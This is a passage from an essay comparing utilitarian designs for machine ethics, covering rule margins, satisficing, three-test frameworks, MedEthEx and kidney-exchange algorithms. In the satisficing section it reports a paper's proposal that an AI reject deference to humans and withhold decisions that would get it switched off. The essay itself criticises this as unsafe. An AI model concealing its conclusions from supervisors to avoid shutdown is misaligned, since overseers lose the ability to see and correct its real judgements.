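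Most of the difficulty lies in that condition. On Varner's account, people who have properly absorbed a rule hesitate to break it even when clear thinking shows that breaking it would produce more happiness. A designer could imitate this by having the machine break a rule only when the calculated gain exceeds a set margin. Suppose breaking a rule would really lose 2 units, and the calculator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit. The calculation will wrongly favour breaking the rule about 2.3% of the time, but a margin of 2 units reduces the error rate to about 1 in 30,000. When breaking the rule would really gain 10 units, the machine will still break it practically every time. Hooker handles such cases with an extra rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even if they have to lie or break a promise.

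The best rules for a machine may be more detailed than the best rules for people. Hooker limits the number and complexity of rules because people have to teach and learn them, but a machine could easily store a million rules. But a rule with an exception for every case in which breaking it would do more good recommends exactly the same acts as act utilitarianism, and people would have as little reason to trust it. The sensible limit for machines is the number of exceptions that the people around them can understand and predict.

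This design gives up some welfare in individual cases. In Hooker's example, your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, nobody could have seen you, and the truth will only cause tension. You follow the rule against lying and admit it. According to act utilitarianism, you have used the best decision procedure but done the wrong act. Rule utilitarianism avoids this conflict by putting the rules into the criterion of rightness, so that an act is right if the best rules permit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains that act utilitarians focus on the effects of individual actions and rule utilitarians on the effects of types of action. Both could install the same code in a robot, but act utilitarians would consider its honest answer a tolerable mistake, while rule utilitarians would consider it right.

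### Good enough welfare

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a machine may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means bringing about enough welfare rather than the most possible. It imagines a medical agent called HedonMed that would find all the acts that are good enough and do any one of them. If HedonMed lacked time or information, it would follow everyday rules like Hare's while it kept calculating. Once it had an answer, it would drop the rule without the hesitation that Varner describes.

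A satisficing machine can stop searching as soon as it finds an acceptable act, which can protect it from the optimiser's curse. Take the afternoon when every way of interfering would make Vera 1 unit worse off and leaving her alone is worth 0. If the threshold for "good enough" is 0, a robot that considers leaving her alone first will stop there and do no harm. If the threshold is 1, leaving her alone isn't good enough, and the robot will keep searching. Each idea for interfering then has about a 2.3% chance of wrongly appearing to meet that threshold, so a robot with 1,000 ideas will almost certainly find one that does and act on it.

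The designer therefore has to set the standard carefully, and the paper gives little guidance on how. It calls a decision adequate if it makes some people happier and nobody unhappy. Taken literally, this would forbid the care robot to sound its alarm whenever that disturbed a neighbour, even if Ana and Ben's flat were certainly on fire. Yet the paper also says a doctor should leave Paul in mild pain so that the medicine can save Peter's life, and its last sentence says machines have a duty to produce "the greatest good", which is maximising again. A low standard creates a different problem. If 10 units are enough, the machine may choose an act worth 12 when an equally easy one is worth 50.

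The paper also answers the objection that moral values can't be turned into numbers. In its example, John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. George has every reason to be offended, because John doesn't seem to understand friendship. The paper replies that rival designs need numbers too. The main rival is EthEl, a robot that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson designed to remind a patient, Edith, to take her medicine. When she is an hour late and in no danger, a reminder scores −1 for respecting her autonomy and 0 for both preventing harm and doing good. Some hours later, it still scores −1 for autonomy but +2 for each of the other two, so EthEl reminds her.

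This is a fair reply to the designers of EthEl, though not to someone who codes a plain prohibition with no scores. But EthEl's kind of design can work with cruder numbers than HedonMed's. EthEl uses a few whole numbers that experts can assign to one familiar kind of case, while HedonMed needs amounts of happiness that it can multiply by probabilities and add up across people.

More worryingly, the paper expects HedonMed's decisions to drift away from ordinary moral judgement as the system learns more, and rejects a duty to defer to humans because human judgement is biased. It also says that if HedonMed knew people would find a decision so inhumane that they would switch the system off, it would have "a decisive reason not to return that decision". Its supervisors would then see only the answers they could accept, and they couldn't tell how far its real conclusions had moved from their own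 moral views. It would be much safer to have the system report its conclusions and let people reject them.

### Welfare as one test of three

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) keep maximisation but apply it last. (Hooker here is John Hooker, not the philosopher Brad Hooker.) They derive three tests from the idea that if certain reasons justify an act for one person, they must justify it for anyone to whom they apply.

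- Generalisation: the reasons for an act must still hold if everyone who has those reasons does the same. A man steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, the shop would install security and he couldn't get away with it, so the theft fails.
- Autonomy: an act must not conflict with other people's ethical plans unless they have given informed consent.
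- Utility: an act must produce at least as much total expected utility as any alternative that passes the other two tests.

They state the utility test in formal logic. In simpler notation, an act A passes only if the agent can rationally believe that

u(A) ≥ u(B) for every act B in F

Here u is total expected utility in the circumstances the agent takes as reasons, and F is the set of available acts that pass the tests of generalisation and autonomy. The utilitarian test depends on what the agent can rationally believe. So a reasonable choice isn't wrong just because it turns out badly, as an earlier version, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), points out.

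Limiting the comparison to F excludes some actions no matter how many lives they would save. For example, it excludes a doctor killing one patient to save five others, because the killing would violate that patient's autonomy.

Data determine whether an act passes, but the principles don't come from data. For example, a self-driving car might push into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap. In some places drivers expect this and make room. In others it would cause accidents, so waiting there produces more utility. A survey of local drivers can show how they would react. Kim and colleagues say that the part of the machine that makes ethical decisions must consist of if-then rules. They add that software could generate the tests for each rule automatically, though the utility test would be harder to generate. Someone still has to supply the utility function u, so the problem of measuring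 welfare remains for every act that gets through.

The design also makes the earlier tests insensitive to risk. In another example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Braking passes the autonomy test because the driver behind might manage to stop, even if that is improbable. Not braking fails because it would kill or badly injure the pedestrian. Braking is the only option left, so the machine brakes without comparing utilities. The second car in the example has one person in it. If it had four, and braking had a 90% chance of killing them all, braking would lead to 3.6 expected deaths instead of one, but it would still pass the test and the machine would brake.

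### Duties weighed by a learned principle

MedEthEx, the adviser on refused treatment, uses three duties chosen by its designers rather than a master principle about welfare. It learned how to settle conflicts between these duties from the four verdicts below. The scores are for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
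|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a deadly infection, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

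Simply adding the scores gives the wrong answer in the antibiotic case, where trying again totals 3 and accepting the refusal totals −2. Weighting the duties can't fix this. Let h, g and r be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Accepting the refusal in the antibiotic case requires 3r to exceed 4h + 4g, so h + g must be less than three-quarters of r. Trying again in the chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2g to exceed 2r, so h + g must be greater than r. No positive weights can satisfy both conditions.

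Anderson and colleagues therefore used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. They made the incorrect examples by swapping the two actions in each case. The program learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

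Harm and benefit each have three levels, and the decision either is or isn't fully autonomous, so there are 18 possible cases. The program accepts the refusal in all nine cases where the decision is fully autonomous. It recommends trying again in seven of the other nine, and accepts the refusal in the two where it does no harm and loses at most a small benefit. Anderson and colleagues would revise the principle if ethicists rejected one of these verdicts.

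Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions, which they think are probably no more reliable than other people's. They add that the method can't help where ethicists disagree. Anderson and colleagues accept that limit and would have an advisory system pass such cases to its user. That is reasonable for an adviser, but a machine that has to act alone can't do it.

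Hooker and Kim also imagine a company that uses false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this would please 10,000 shareholders. To prevent this, they argue, the program would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. That is a good argument against adding up scores for duties, but the learned principle doesn't add them, and it lets a fully autonomous refusal win however much harm the refusal does. MedEthEx has nearly the opposite problem, since its scale stops at 2 and can't represent 10,000 beneficiaries.

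The designers kept part of utilitarianism, in that the score for each duty is meant to reflect how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it reaches. But the total does not settle the decision by itself. MedEthEx accepts the man's refusal of the antibiotic, while HedonMed could override it if his welfare required that.

### Kidney exchange

Maximising works much better in a narrow setting where people have already agreed on the options and on what to count, such as a kidney exchange. In these exchanges, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. For example, a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B can swap with a patient of type B whose donor is type A. Exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to choose the swaps.

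*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) examines how the algorithm should break ties. If two pairs with a type B patient are waiting and only one can swap, two transplants will take place whichever pair the algorithm picks. Standard software breaks such ties arbitrarily.

The researchers first asked 100 online workers which facts about patients a policy on allocating kidneys should and shouldn't consider. The workers listed age 80 times as a factor to consider and 10 times as one to ignore, though the instructions had used it as an example. They listed health behaviour, such as drinking, 53 times as a factor to consider and 5 times as one to ignore, and general health 44 times and 9 times. Then 289 other workers judged all 28 pairs of eight fictional patients, which gave 8,092 choices. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and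 had no other serious illness won 94.0% of comparisons. A 70-year-old who had been a heavy drinker and had skin cancer in remission won 6.4%.

The researchers turned these choices into scores with a model in which patient i beats patient j with probability

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The most favoured kind of patient scored 1 and the least favoured about 0.0028. If the algorithm had maximised the total of these scores, it would have treated one patient of the most favoured kind as equal to 361 of the least favoured. Freedman and colleagues avoided this because nobody had asked the workers to compare different numbers of patients. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then looks for the highest total score among the plans that achieve that number.

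In 20 simulations of five years each, about 61.7% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. The new algorithm matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, running from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed, so the sizes of the scores, which are a major difficulty elsewhere, mattered very little here. The priorities mainly affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

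All five inputs are unusually easy to supply in kidney exchange. The options are the possible sets of swaps, and doctors can test whether a donor and patient are compatible. The people who count are those in the pool, each transplant is worth 1, and the algorithm adds up the transplants. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, but exchanges can do it with optimisation software.

The problem is easier partly because it leaves out much of welfare. Suppose one plan saves Paula and a patient who would gain 40 years of life, and another saves Paula and two patients who would gain 10 years each. The algorithm selects the second plan because it includes three transplants, although the first adds 20 more years. The public's priorities don't necessarily match welfare either. The workers preferred a light drinker with cancer in remission to a heavy drinker without cancer, and a utilitarian would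 want to know whether they were predicting results or assigning blame. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange, and they think such an exchange should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other staff.

### Still utilitarian, still top-down?

Some of these designs succeed by giving up utilitarianism. Anderson and colleagues rejected the theory deliberately, and Kim and colleagues forbid some acts even when they would produce the most welfare. A kidney exchange has the form of a utilitarian sum, but it counts transplants instead of welfare.

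Designers can still apply utilitarianism by giving a machine rules, if they choose the rules for their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism broadly enough to include views that judge an act by the consequences of a general rule. Even a strict act utilitarian can install rules in a robot, as long as the reason is total welfare. Satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough, is also compatible with act utilitarianism if the designer uses it to save time. But if the designer thinks that enough welfare is all morality requires, the machine no longer follows act utilitarianism, which requires the best available act. In practice, one can tell whether designers are utilitarian by asking what would make them change the program, since utilitarians would replace a rule on learning that another would do more good.

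The complaint that such designs aren't top-down applies more strongly to MedEthEx, which started with stated duties but learned from examples how to rank them. Freedman and colleagues call their own method a hybrid. They object to pure top-down design because ethicists support many different theories and the theories are too vague to implement. But the most important instruction in their algorithm, to carry out as many transplants as possible, didn't come from the public. The workers' judgements affect only what the algorithm does after it has met that instruction.

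Rules chosen for their results are still top-down, even if the machine's code doesn't refer to happiness, because the designers derived the rules from the principle. Another team might arrive at the same rules by copying what experienced nurses do. The two teams' robots would behave identically, but only the first team would have checked whether the rules produced the most welfare.
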